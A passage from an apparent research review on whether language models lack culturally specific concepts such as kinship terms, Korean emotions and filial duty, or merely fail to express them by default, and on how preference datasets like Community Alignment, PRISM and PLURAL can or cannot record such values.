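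The older evidence comes from machine translation. In December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 50 English sentences about relatives into five languages. They measured each error by counting steps in a hierarchy of family concepts, where "elder brother" is two steps from "younger brother", by way of "brother". The average error in sentences with a lexical gap ranged from 1.00 in Russian to 1.58 in Korean, compared with 0.34 to 1.12 across all sentences. Each language had only 6 to 19 gaps, so the exact figures are uncertain.

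The system translated a younger brother as an "elder brother" in Japanese, Hungarian, Korean and Mongolian. The English sentence said he was younger, so this looks more like a default than missing knowledge. Hungarian has a common word for "sibling", *testvér*, which would have avoided the error.

Jung and colleagues also summarise a 2024 study by Ebrahimi and von der Wense of question answering in Catalan, German, Farsi, Hindi and Vietnamese. On questions involving lexical gaps, models did worse with machine translations than with ideal ones, and the loss was greater for languages more distant from English. Better translations recovered some of the loss, so part of it came from the translation rather than from what the models knew.

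Newer models still have difficulty with family terms. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five open-weight models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts stated the exact relationship, such as "father's elder brother", and each model wrote 462 messages. The researchers also tested whether two of the models could pick the right word from four options.

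| Model | Picked the right word | Wrote an accepted word |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | not tested | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | not tested | 49% |
| Sarvam-M | not tested | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 24% |

Pardasani and Singh warn against concluding that GPT-OSS knows the words but doesn't use them, because the multiple-choice test was easier than writing messages in several ways. It showed the answer among the options, and the wrong options were not deliberately close to the right one. A model also only had to reply with a letter, whereas the messages required it to write in the local script. Llama wrote no Korean script in any of its 162 Korean messages. The scoring program may also have rejected some valid regional forms.

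The pattern of errors is better evidence for a default. In Hindi, GPT-OSS scored 90 percentage points higher on relatives from the father's side than on matching relatives from the mother's side. It wrote *dadiji*, a word for the father's mother, when the prompt asked for the maternal grandmother. GLM-5.1 showed a difference of only 3 points, so a large gap isn't inevitable in language models. If GPT-OSS does have a default, stating the exact relationship in the prompt was not enough to change it.

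### Does a definition help?

If a model lacks a concept, we could try defining it in the prompt. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two Korean emotions that have no English equivalent. *Jeong* is a deep bond that grows through shared experience and mutual care. *Han* combines suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing, and is tied to Korean history.

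Their benchmark contains 1,360 Korean dialogues. They adapted 1,280 from an English collection, replacing details that would seem odd in Korea, and wrote 40 new ones for each of the two Korean emotions. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2 and EXAONE 3.0, which is made by the Korean company LG) and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had to pick the emotion in a dialogue from a list of 34.

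When the list included *jeong* and *han* without definitions, the models almost never chose them correctly. Adding definitions from a standard Korean dictionary worked better than adding English translations of those definitions, but accuracy still peaked at 17.7% for *jeong* and 13.5% for *han*. Lee and colleagues conclude that models need to acquire this kind of cultural understanding in pretraining, and that a prompt can't supply it.

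This is the best evidence here for missing knowledge, but it isn't very strong. The models averaged only 33% on the 32 emotions that Korean and English share, so the whole task was hard for them. It was also stricter for the Korean emotions, because each dialogue about *jeong* or *han* had only one correct label, while a dialogue about a shared emotion could have several. The definitions also lacked detail. The dictionary describes *jeong* as little more than a feeling of love or closeness, which leaves out the shared history. A model that relied on this definition could easily choose another warm emotion.

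The models also wrote replies to the dialogues, and four Korean raters scored these replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. Claude averaged 4.64, EXAONE 3.71, Llama 2.94, Qwen2 2.14 and Mistral 2.04. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. EXAONE's lead over models of similar size suggests that Korean training text helps, but the scale also covered grammar, so some of the lead may reflect better Korean. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't fully separate language from culture. Claude's high score suggests that a model trained on enough text can reply suitably in Korean without specialising in it.

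Newer models can make good use of definitions when the concept is simple. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested four models on 500 family puzzles in two versions. One version used ordinary English, such as "Julia and Ben are siblings", and the other used invented words with definitions, such as "wug (x,y) means x and y are siblings". When the models had to answer immediately, all four did better with ordinary words. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65% with ordinary words and 29% with invented ones, while the larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 98% and 93%.

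Pashby then let the models reason before answering. With up to 512 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scored about 84% on the ordinary version and 85% on the invented one. So a model may need to reason to apply a definition that it could apply without reasoning if it knew the word. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain *xiào* in a prompt, but *xiào* is harder to define than a sibling, because no half-sentence definition would settle whether someone can take a job in Vancouver.

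Reasoning can also help a model use knowledge it already contains. *CultureScope* (2025) found that models did better with reasoning on when questions were about Chinese culture, but not when they were about Spanish-speaking cultures. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, were trained on more Chinese text. The paper argues that reasoning can't fully make up for missing knowledge. If that's right, a score that rises with reasoning suggests the model had knowledge it wasn't using, and a score that stays flat is at least consistent with the knowledge being missing.

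### What models assume when nobody names a culture

A more direct way to look for a default is to ask the same question with and without naming a culture. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, complete sentences such as "Death is like…". The prompts covered five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no culture. Twenty attempts at each combination gave 600 metaphors, all in English.

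Chang and colleagues turned the metaphors into embeddings and checked whether those written for no particular culture were closer to the American ones than to the others. They were significantly closer to the American ones in 6 of 20 comparisons, and the reverse was true in 2. The other 12, including all four for family, showed no significant difference. This is mixed evidence for an American default, and it comes from a single model.

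When asked for metaphors about death in India, the model wrote 17 times out of 20 about a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. For death in China, it mostly wrote about a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old idiom. The model had clearly learned something relevant about each country, and naming the country was enough to bring it out. But it kept repeating the same image, even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid clichés. A developer who used such a model to write answers "from an Indian perspective" could get the same perspective repeatedly. Without metaphors from people in India, though, we can't say how much more varied the answers should have been.

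In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) examined defaults on a much larger scale. They took descriptions of customs in 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas website and had a language model turn them into 9,261 everyday situations. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. In Indonesia, according to the Atlas, the host should open it later. Three open-weight models then gave advice in English, and two other models judged whether the advice fitted the local custom.

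| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Situation and country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Situation, country and true custom | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Situation, country and false custom | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The first three rows show roughly how much of the problem comes from the models' defaults rather than from missing knowledge. Naming the country raised the scores by 14 to 23 points, although it gave the models no information about the custom, so they must already have known those customs and not used them. Stating the custom added another 21 to 34 points. This second gain is roughly an upper limit on the effect of missing knowledge, because the models may have known some of these customs but needed a stronger hint to use them.

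The models clearly defaulted to the customs of English-speaking countries. When the prompt named no country, their advice fitted customs in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country cut this difference to 7 to 9 points. Arif and colleagues found the same default inside the models when they compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without the country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed that state least in all three models, as though the prompt had already named it.

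### Overridden knowledge

The last row of the table shows that models readily abandon correct answers when given a false statement. When told that Indonesians open presents immediately, they usually advised the host to do so. Arif and colleagues wanted to know whether the false statement had removed the correct answer or only overridden it.

Transformers pass information from earlier words to later ones through a mechanism called attention. The researchers switched off the attention that carried information from the false statement to the answer, but left the statement in the prompt. They did this for Llama and Gemma, and looked separately at situations each model had answered correctly when given only the country.

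| Advice that fitted the true custom, despite a false statement | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the custom, statement readable | 26% | 18% |
| Knew the custom, statement blocked in a few middle layers | 66% | 73% |
| Knew the custom, statement blocked in all layers | 89% | 86% |
| Did not know the custom, statement readable | 7% | 7% |
| Did not know the custom, statement blocked in all layers | 14% | 26% |

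The third row is the expected result, since blocking a statement in every layer is much like never having made it, and the model should return to its earlier answer. The second row is more informative. Blocking the statement in just four of Llama's 32 layers restored most of the correct answers, even though the other layers could still use it. This suggests that the model still had the knowledge, and that the false statement displaced it at an identifiable point in the model's processing.

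The prompt's wording also had a large effect. When the prompt presented the false custom as coming from a guide to local customs, at most 8% of the advice fitted the true custom. When the user expressed doubt about the false custom, 43% to 91% of the advice did, depending on the model. Prompting can therefore improve this behaviour or make it worse.

The team then trained the models to resist false statements, which raised the share of correct advice to between 85% and 93%, even for eight countries not in the training data. But when the prompt gave only the country, the score stayed below 79% for every model and training method they tried. That shortfall looks more like missing knowledge. The training also made the models slightly less likely to accept real customs. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model could dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community, which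 would be a serious fault in a system for finding out what people value.

### From emotions and relatives to values

None of these experiments tests a value that English has no word for. Arif and colleagues come closest to testing values, because 3,495 of their situations included a statement about one, such as "Avoiding harm or offense to others is important." Given only the value and the situation, the models chose the fitting one of two options in 82% to 94% of cases, but wrote fitting advice in only 61% to 75%. Adding the value to prompts that already gave the country improved the advice by 8 to 13 points, so naming a value does help a model use it. But all of these values came from Schwartz's refined list and are easy to state in English.

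Results for emotion and kinship terms may not carry over to values. A word for an aunt is either correct or incorrect for a given relative, and *han* names a feeling, whereas a value has to affect a judgment about what someone should do. The gap detector might also miss differences between near-equivalents such as *bu daode* and "immoral", because a model may well place them close together.

The editorial *Выявление культурно обусловленных различий в значении слова с помощью трехъязычных векторных пространств* compares word embeddings for Russian, French and Lingala, a Central African language. It argues that language models reduce the Lingala word *malamu*, which carries moral and social meaning, to a generic "good". It uses this example to illustrate a method and does not claim to have shown a systematic bias.

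Arif and colleagues' design could work for *xiào*. A researcher could ask for advice about the job in Vancouver four times, first with no culture named, then with Taiwan named, then with the word *xiào*, and finally with a full explanation of it. If the model gave weight to the duty as soon as the prompt mentioned Taiwan, it had the concept but wasn't using it by default. If it did so only after the explanation, it probably lacked the concept. Scoring the answers would be the harder part. A researcher can look up when to open a present in the Cultural Atlas, but people in Taiwan don't all agree about what *xiào* requires of a daughter with a job offer abroad.

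## How do model-written answers limit the values people can choose?

If a model leaves filial duty out of its ordinary advice, it may also leave it out of the candidate answers that developers use models to write for preference datasets. People can only choose among the answers they see, so these datasets could fail to record a value that seldom appears in the answers, even if everyone making the choices holds it.

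### Why a shared value cancels out

In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two answers' scores affects the choice. Suppose again that a person's score for answer $y$ is a weighted sum, $r(y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(y)$. Here $f_k(y)$ is how strongly the answer expresses value $k$, and $w_k$ is how much the person cares about that value. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,[f_k(A)-f_k(B)]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

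If A and B express value $k$ equally strongly, the term for $k$ is zero whatever its weight. If this happens in every pair, weights of 0, 3 and −3 all predict the same choices. Neither more comparisons of the same sort nor a better training algorithm will reveal the right weight. Statisticians say such a weight is not identified.

Suppose the accountant in Taipei gives practical usefulness a weight of 1 and filial duty a weight of 3, while a colleague gives them weights of 1 and 0. They compare three answers to the question about a job in Vancouver. Answer A recommends healthy boundaries (usefulness 0.2, filial duty 0). Answer B lists pros and cons (usefulness 0.8, filial duty 0). Answer C says that the parents' years of care create a duty to stay near them (usefulness 0.2, filial duty 1).

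| Choice | Accountant | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 65% | 65% |
| C over B | 92% | 35% |

Nobody could tell the two women apart from the first comparison, however often they repeated it. The second separates them immediately.

The term also disappears when both answers express the value strongly, so a value can be too common in the answers to measure, as well as too rare. If every answer that mentions filial duty also mentions religion to the same degree, people's choices reveal only the sum of the two weights.

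*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's "measurable preferences", the ways in which its paired answers differ, from its "expressed preferences", the differences that predict people's choices. In one of the paper's examples, the two answers to each prompt are either both secular or both traditional, so the dataset can't measure a preference between secular and traditional values, no matter who chooses.

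Real reward models are neural networks and don't have to score answers with a weighted sum. One might give a high score to an answer about filial duty because people had liked other answers that mentioned relatives. But that score would be a guess based on a related value, and it would be wrong for the colleague.

### How often would a value turn up by chance?

Developers usually generate candidate answers separately, from one model or several. They rely on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next token, to make the answers differ. If each answer has a probability $p$ of expressing some value, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of four does so is

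$$1-(1-p)^4$$

With $p = 0.04$, this is about 15%, and with $p = 0.085$, it is about 30%. These probabilities are illustrations, because how likely a value is to come up depends on the prompt. A request for help talking to one's mother is more likely to produce a traditional answer than a request for a blog headline.

Generating more answers raises the chance of including the value only slowly. At $p = 0.04$, it would take 23 answers to reach a 60% chance, and few people would read that many before choosing. For a narrower value with $p = 0.001$, only about 0.4% of four-answer sets would include it.

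If 4% of answers are traditional and 96% are secular, about 85% of four-answer sets will be entirely secular. In those sets, a preference for secular answers is as hard to detect as a preference for traditional ones.

### Comparing 15,000 people with 21 models

The most thorough study of this problem is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta. It compares where people and models fall on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values.

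The researchers began with a small exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Participants judged prepared answers, described an alternative if they disliked all of them, and wrote their preferred answers to four further prompts. The researchers then sorted these answers by the values they reflected. They had selected four dimensions in advance, and gave priority to Inglehart and Welzel's two because those stood out most.

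For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses of a chatbot, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?". Each participant saw 20 of them, with four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The same model wrote the other three to differ on one dimension, with one at each end and one balanced. In 70% of the sets of answers, that dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's, and in the rest it was gender roles or individualism. Professional translators produced the versions in other languages.

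The researchers gave each secular-rational choice 1 point, each balanced choice 0.5 and each traditional choice 0, then averaged each person's points. They scored self-expression, balanced and survival choices the same way. Scores in every country centred on "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants formed by the two scales.

They then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and placed it on the same scale. It agreed with the researchers' labels in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values.

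Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at or above both. When they generated sets of four answers, on average only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Changing the temperature did not consistently help, since more random wording does not necessarily mean more varied values.

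The human scores leave out every choice of the default Llama answer, which people chose 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it, because it usually duplicated the secular or self-expression option and so made that side more likely to be chosen. When they included it, the human scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people still leaned towards survival values, and scores on the traditional-secular dimension remained balanced. Still, if Americans chose the default answer over three alternatives 61% of the time, the model isn't failing most of them. They may have liked the answer's style, or not cared about the values in an answer about productivity hacks.

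Each person's score also rests on few choices. If the two dimensions were equally common, a typical American would have had only about three choices left on each after the exclusion. Someone picking at random could easily score well above or below the middle, so chance must explain part of the spread, and the 41% is only a rough figure. The coverage figures of 15% and 30% don't have this problem because they don't depend on the human scores.

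The bias was weaker in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, models mostly stayed in the same quadrant but were more spread out, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. The same model can evidently express different values depending on the language of the prompt. For example, when asked to introduce a paper about the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but in Hindi it emphasised that Wikipedia is free, neutral and saves time.

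The human scores, by contrast, looked similar in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey covers topics such as God, abortion and national pride. The countries might well have differed more on questions about what children owe their parents.

### Asking for four different answers at once

Answers from different models are often similar too, so drawing candidates from several models may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each write 50 answers to open-ended questions, and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each question. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive way of answering.

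Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this shows. They argue that comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated prompts was too easy a test, because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. They still found some similarity and left open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, contrary to the original claim that developers would need to change how they train models.

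Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompt. Their method, negatively correlated sampling, makes a candidate set less likely to include an answer similar to one already in it. They prompted a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each. Because the model writes all four responses in one output, the later ones can depend on the earlier ones.

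GPT-4o wrote four separate replies to someone who was procrastinating and wanted to chat. Every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the person's mind or what they were putting off. When asked for replies that reflected diverse values, it wrote one that suggested five minutes of work and another that defended slowing down and enjoying a conversation.

Across the models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt named neither value.

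The negative correlation that gives the method its name probably can't explain an increase this large on its own. If 4% of answers are traditional, at most 16% of four-answer sets can contain one, and only if no set contains two. For 60% of sets to contain one, at least 15% of all answers have to be traditional. So the request must also have made the models express traditional values more often.

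### Does the variety affect what a model learns?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people discussed values and other topics with chatbots. They chose it as the most diverse open preference dataset then available. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three versions of the candidate answers:

- separate answers from Llama 3.3 70B
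- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 older models
- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together after the request for diverse values.

In each version, a judge based on GPT-4o chose the answer that best fitted a target value, such as traditional values. It simulated a person who cared only about that value, so annotator disagreement could not explain a failure to learn the preference. The researchers tried four methods on two Llama models. One put ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt, and another trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two added a further stage to this training, either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers and the training reinforces those that score best.

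The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for DPO on the larger model:

| Target value | Separate answers, one model | PRISM's original answers | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
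| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

All four methods did poorly with PRISM's original answers, with win rates between 49% and 65%. The models learned little from thousands of perfectly consistent choices. When the answers in a set were equally traditional, the researchers had to pick one arbitrarily, so the training data often contained noise instead of a preference.

The diverse answers did better than PRISM's in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was survival values when the smaller model was given examples in its prompt. The diverse answers also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which models already express by default. The cancellation argument predicts this, because a preference for secular answers can't show up when every answer is secular.

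Because the judge was the same in all three versions, the win rates show what the candidate answers contributed. But that judge both chose the training answers and graded the results, so the win rates don't show that people would notice or like the change.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Value Drifts*. They classified answers in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, by whether their stance on topics such as immigration and abortion was supportive, opposed or neutral. Preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in style, such as tone or length. Training on these datasets barely changed the stances that models expressed.

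The team then had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer for each of 9,453 prompts. With these answers, DPO changed the models' stances considerably, especially when the preferred stance was one the model already tended to take. But proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, still barely changed stances on immigration. Varied answers therefore seem necessary for this kind of learning, but not always sufficient.

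Bhatia and colleagues also found that models acquired most of their stances earlier, when they learned to imitate example answers. About 72% of the relevant examples in one popular collection, WildChat, were neutral, while 67% of those in another, Alpaca, were supportive. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral, and those trained on Alpaca became more supportive. So a value can be missing from a model's answers before anyone compares them. The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

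### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, more than eight times as many as PRISM. The comparisons come from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. A typical participant made 67 comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see how much they disagreed. People also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

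Participants first responded to prepared prompts and then wrote their own, on subjects such as work, religion or family. In the first turn of each conversation, they chose among three answers that Llama 3.3 70B had generated together and one default answer. In later turns, the model generated all four together. It also produced the default answers, so the dataset's variety is limited to what one model could produce.

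The participants were also not fully representative. They had to read instructions in English and give reasons in English when asked. This excluded people who speak no English, who might be the most likely to rely on concepts that English lacks. The researchers also struggled to recruit people with less education and couldn't balance the sample on education.

### What "diverse values" meant in practice

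Movva and colleagues later examined what this request had produced. Their team included Smitha Milli, one of the leaders of the Community Alignment study. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of paired answers. This network breaks each difference down into a small number of recurring features, which another model then described in words. Finally, they used a logistic model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices, holding answer length constant.

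Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to discuss something related to their values, which makes the comparison between the two projects informative. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. On abortion, for instance, one answer might give information and the other decline to. Community Alignment's answers differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned community ties, technology, social justice or environmental sustainability.

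Some of this variety was unhelpful. Answers that emphasised sustainability appeared in 13% of pairs, and their win rate was 34 percentage points lower. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, someone who wanted ideas for an elegant outfit got advice about renting clothes or buying them second-hand. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that people dislike environmental concern, even though they only disliked answers that didn't address their request.

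This could also happen with filial duty. If a model inserted *xiào* into advice about what to wear to a wedding, the accountant would sensibly reject that answer, and the dataset would count her choice as evidence against a value she holds. Mentioning a value where it is irrelevant may therefore do more harm than omitting it, because the data would misrepresent how much the value matters to people rather than leave that unknown.

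More encouragingly, answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority had a win rate 17 points higher, and how much people liked them varied by country, even though the original survey had found the countries largely similar on its two broad dimensions. But individuals differed by far the most in whether they preferred answers with paragraphs or bulleted lists.

We can't tell from Movva and colleagues' method whether particular local values appeared in the answers, because they analysed only the English part of the data and allowed for just 32 features. One feature contrasts open communication with strict boundaries, which is close to the choice between answers B and A in the Vancouver example. A dataset can contain many such comparisons without including answer C.

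### Do the models lack these values or just not express them?

Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about a wide range of values but express only some of them by default. Their results support this for the values they tested. A general request for diversity brought out traditional values, even though nobody had mentioned them to the models. This is evidence against the strong form of the worry about conceptual gaps, that models couldn't write the missing answers however we asked.

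The evidence is much weaker for concepts like *xiào*, because the study tested only for values at the ends of dimensions chosen in advance. Traditional values include both religion and parent–child ties, so the judge would count an answer as traditional whether it recommended prayer or explained a daughter's duty to her parents, and the rise to 60% could have occurred without any answers about filial duty.

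Zhang and colleagues chose two broad, well-known dimensions because they wanted a strong negative result. They reason that a dataset that can't record even these is unlikely to record narrower values, which seems sound. They acknowledge that their positive result is weaker, since success with two broad dimensions doesn't guarantee success with other values, but they point out that many of the diverse answers expressed values that fit neither dimension.

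A request for "diverse values" can also return only the values that the model generates. A model with a conceptual gap, which treats *xiào* as a synonym for respect, might include an answer about respecting one's parents, and the set would look varied. A model without that gap might still choose only career, family, health and adventure. In either case, the accountant could not use the answers to show that she cares about filial duty in particular.

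Participants in Community Alignment could write their own prompts, which partly solves this problem. If someone extended the project to Taiwan, the accountant could ask about *xiào* herself, but all four answers would then probably discuss it. Her choice might show which interpretation of *xiào* she prefers, but it would show how much the duty matters to her only if some answers advised her to take the job anyway.

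## Which values can current alignment datasets record?

Some datasets give people less freedom than Community Alignment to raise a value such as *xiào* themselves, and a few give them more. Whether a dataset can record a value depends on who chose the questions, who wrote the answers, and whether people could add something beyond the options given.

Two of the main datasets reuse existing surveys. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which tests models on survey questions. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned survey answers into a preference dataset of the same name.

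Others collect new material from people, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people talk to chatbots about subjects they cared about. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, asked native speakers to rate answers about their own cultures. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built Re3Culture, which asks people to rank the values behind their answers, for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*

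| Dataset | People, countries and languages | Who chose the questions | Who wrote the answers | Source of the value categories | Can a participant name an unlisted value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | National survey samples; English text | Survey designers | Survey designers, as fixed options | Survey topics | No |
| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries; English text | Language models, working from survey questions | Language models | Survey questions judged to be about values | No |
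| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries; English | Participants | 21 language models | No fixed list | Yes, in a profile, prompts and feedback |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries; English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | Researchers and participants | One language model | No fixed list | Yes, in prompts and reasons |
| CARE | Nine native speakers, plus nine to check agreement; Arabic, Chinese and Japanese | Existing collections and native speakers | Mostly nine language models | Five types of question, such as social norms | Only by writing a question about it |
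| Re3Culture | Over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Researchers, then participants | Participants | A separate list for each question | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column doesn't guarantee that the value affects a model. Standard preference training uses only the choices or ratings, so a value named in a comment has no effect unless a developer also uses the comment.

### Survey questions as a test

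GlobalOpinionQA contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, Durmus and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to each option with the share of people in a country who chose it. When they asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%. In the survey, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that option.

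The dataset can also reveal stereotypes in a model's answers. Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, and it assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable". Only about 31% of Russians surveyed had given that answer.

But the data show only which option people picked. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, national figures don't explain why a particular person holds a belief. Two people might agree that employers should favour citizens when jobs are scarce, one out of loyalty to her neighbours and the other because he is afraid of losing his own job. GlobalOpinionQA counts their answers as the same. Durmus and colleagues used fixed options so that they could score responses objectively.

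### How PLURAL turns a survey into training data

PLURAL, from July 2026, starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. Between 2017 and 2022, the two programmes surveyed 156,658 people in 92 countries. They used nationally representative samples, face-to-face interviews and translated questionnaires, so respondents didn't need to know English or have a crowdworking account.

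Agarwal and colleagues first arranged the survey's items into the 59 groups in which interviewers had asked them. They then kept only the groups about values, using Rokeach's distinction between three kinds of belief:

- prescriptive beliefs, about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient
- descriptive beliefs, about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair
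- primitive beliefs, which are basic convictions such as belief in God. The team also put personal practices here, such as how often someone attends religious services.

The researchers argue that only prescriptive beliefs indicate what an AI should recommend in a dilemma. Two of them labelled every group separately and agreed on 79.7% of the groups. They kept the 35 groups that either of them had called prescriptive, added six after a second look, and removed the other 18, which left 41.

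This filter was fairly lenient, but it can remove a value that the survey asked about. For example, a woman may visit a temple every week because she believes she owes it to her ancestors, yet these rules count her answer as a habit.

The team then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and question group, a language model received the person's demographic details and their answers to the questions. It wrote five triplets, each containing a question someone might ask an AI, a reply this person should prefer and a reply they should reject. The team used a second prompt to expand the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. They chose the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 so that no single model's habits would dominate. In one triplet, a mother of two who lives in a Zimbabwean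 village and is her family's only earner asks what she should do if she has to defend her country in a war.

Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five triplets each would give 410,000. They checked 50 triplets by hand and judged that 98% reflected the person's survey answers.

### How much survived the conversion

To test whether the preferred and rejected replies still reflected differences between countries, the team trained a simple classifier to guess where people came from. They used 500 people, 100 each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The classifier named the right country 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 78.0% when the team instead represented each person by the average difference between the embeddings of their preferred and rejected replies.

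Most of the national differences therefore survived. But the models that wrote the triplets evidently had information about where people lived, since the scenarios include local details. Some of the 78.0% could come from preferences those models associate with Japanese or Brazilian people. Taking the difference between the two replies removes only what they have in common.

The team also used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on one country's triplets at a time, then tested it on GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions, which were not used in the training data. A language model scored the trained model's answers to 900 dilemmas from 1 to 7, and the team compared the averages with the country's own scores. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three countries in between. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by at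 most 6.3%.

Much of this improvement seems to come from the survey answers. Training a model on about 5,000 triplets based on invented Indian personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on 5,000 Indian triplets from PLURAL reduced it by 18.1%.

Even so, the trained models were not close to their targets. After training on Indian answers, the model's error for India fell from 1.304 points to 0.943, which is still larger than the average difference of 0.494 points between the profiles of any two of these five countries. Part of this error may come from a mismatch of scales, because the countries' scores are based on managers' answers to questionnaires and the model's are based on another model's judgement of its advice.

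The five trained models also differed little from one another, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the real countries. Training a model to imitate the preferred replies, without DPO, preserved up to 30%. PLURAL therefore contains national differences that are lost in DPO training.

Finally, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers and said which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They saw dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL-trained model's answer over the untrained model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The probability of choosing it over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil.

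### Why these tests can't detect a missing value

All of this is good evidence that PLURAL preserves much of what the survey recorded, but it could not show whether the survey left something out.

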